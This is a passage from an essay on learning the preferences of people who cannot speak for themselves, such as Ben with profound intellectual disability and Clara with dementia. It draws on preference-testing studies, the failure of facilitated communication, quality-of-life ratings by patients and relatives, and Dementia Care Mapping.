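Researchers can test Ben's present preferences just as directly. In 1985 Gary Pace and colleagues worked with six people who had profound intellectual disabilities. They presented 16 things one at a time, including a light, a fan, food and music, and recorded which ones each person reached for or moved towards. They then checked whether each person would perform simple actions to earn their favourites.

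If someone reaches for everything, an observer can't rank their preferences. Wayne Fisher and colleagues (1992) therefore offered things in pairs. They found that this separated strong preferences from weak ones more clearly than offering things one at a time, and better predicted which things people would work for. Testing 16 items against one another takes 120 pairs, which is tiring, so carers may prefer to compare a few at a time. If Ben can't reach, they can give him a switch that plays a record only while he presses it, or watch his face, breathing and muscle tone.

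Predictions about what a person likes can be checked against how the person responds, and familiar carers aren't always right. Carolyn Green and colleagues (1988) asked staff what seven people with profound disabilities liked and then tested the same people systematically. The staff's answers didn't match the test results well. Things that staff believed a person liked worked as rewards only if the person had also approached them in the test. Ben's carers may be sure that he loves the hymn his mother used to sing because they haven't noticed that he is responding to the carer who hums it.

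Interpreters can make much worse mistakes when they help someone produce words. In facilitated communication, a helper supports a disabled person's hand or arm while the person types. During the 1980s and early 1990s, many families were overjoyed to read fluent messages from relatives who had never spoken. Douglas Wheeler and colleagues (1993) showed pictures to 12 autistic people and their helpers, sometimes showing each a different picture without telling the helper. None of the 12 typed a picture's name correctly unless the helper had seen it too. Most helpers sincerely believed that they were only steadying a hand.

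A machine that turned Ben's gestures and brain activity into sentences could make the same mistake far more convincingly, because it would be so good at writing what a gentle, music-loving man might say. One safeguard, based on Wheeler's method, would be to give Ben something the machine can't see or hear, such as a new record through headphones, and check whether the machine's sentences reflect it. But this would test only sentences about what Ben has experienced, and could not reveal his opinion of a treatment he doesn't understand.

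Even careful testing shows only which of the offered options a person prefers. Ben may choose the fan over the light every time and care very little about either. He may also choose familiar music mainly because nobody has played him anything else, so carers should keep offering new things and repeat the tests. They can also predict how he will react to a swimming pool next month. Wilkinson and colleagues rule out a formal role for predictions of his future preferences, but short-term predictions like this are worth making because carers can use them to spare him distress and can check them against how he reacts.

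### How Clara rates her life, and how her daughter rates it

Many people with dementia can rate their own quality of life. Rebecca Logsdon and colleagues developed the Quality of Life in Alzheimer's Disease scale, on which people rate 13 simple items from poor to excellent, including mood, energy, family, friends and the ability to do things for fun. In a 2002 study, they found that most people who scored above 10 on a common 30-point test of memory and orientation could complete the scale reliably. That includes many people with moderate dementia, though Clara's dementia may now be too advanced.

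When relatives and patients answer the same questionnaire about the patient's quality of life, relatives usually give lower ratings. The two groups also agree only modestly about which patients are doing well. Richard Schulz and colleagues (2013) linked part of the gap to the carers' own state, since those who were depressed or felt heavily burdened tended to see the patient's life as worse. An exhausted daughter, for example, may notice mostly what her cheerful mother has lost.

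This doesn't prove that the patients are right. Some people with dementia don't realise how much they have lost, so a woman might rate her memory as good because she doesn't remember her lapses. Her daughter is probably a better judge of her abilities. But the woman may be right that she is enjoying herself, partly because she doesn't know what she has lost.

Simon Pickard and Sara Knight (2005) point out that researchers can ask a daughter how she rates her mother's life or how she thinks her mother would rate it. These questions resemble best interests and substituted judgement respectively, and a form that doesn't specify which one to answer will collect a mixture of answers to both. If Clara's daughter rates Clara's life at 25 out of 52 from her own point of view and 36 when she answers as her mother would, a doctor who sees only the 25 might conclude that Clara is unhappy.

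When Clara can no longer answer questions, trained observers can help find out what she prefers. In Dementia Care Mapping, a method developed in Britain, an observer sits in a care home's shared rooms and notes every five minutes what each resident is doing and how content or distressed they seem. Several observers can watch the same afternoon and compare notes, so their judgements are easier to check than one relative's impression. They could establish that Clara is happier in the garden than in the dining room, and by roughly how much. If they disagreed, they could observe her again the next day.
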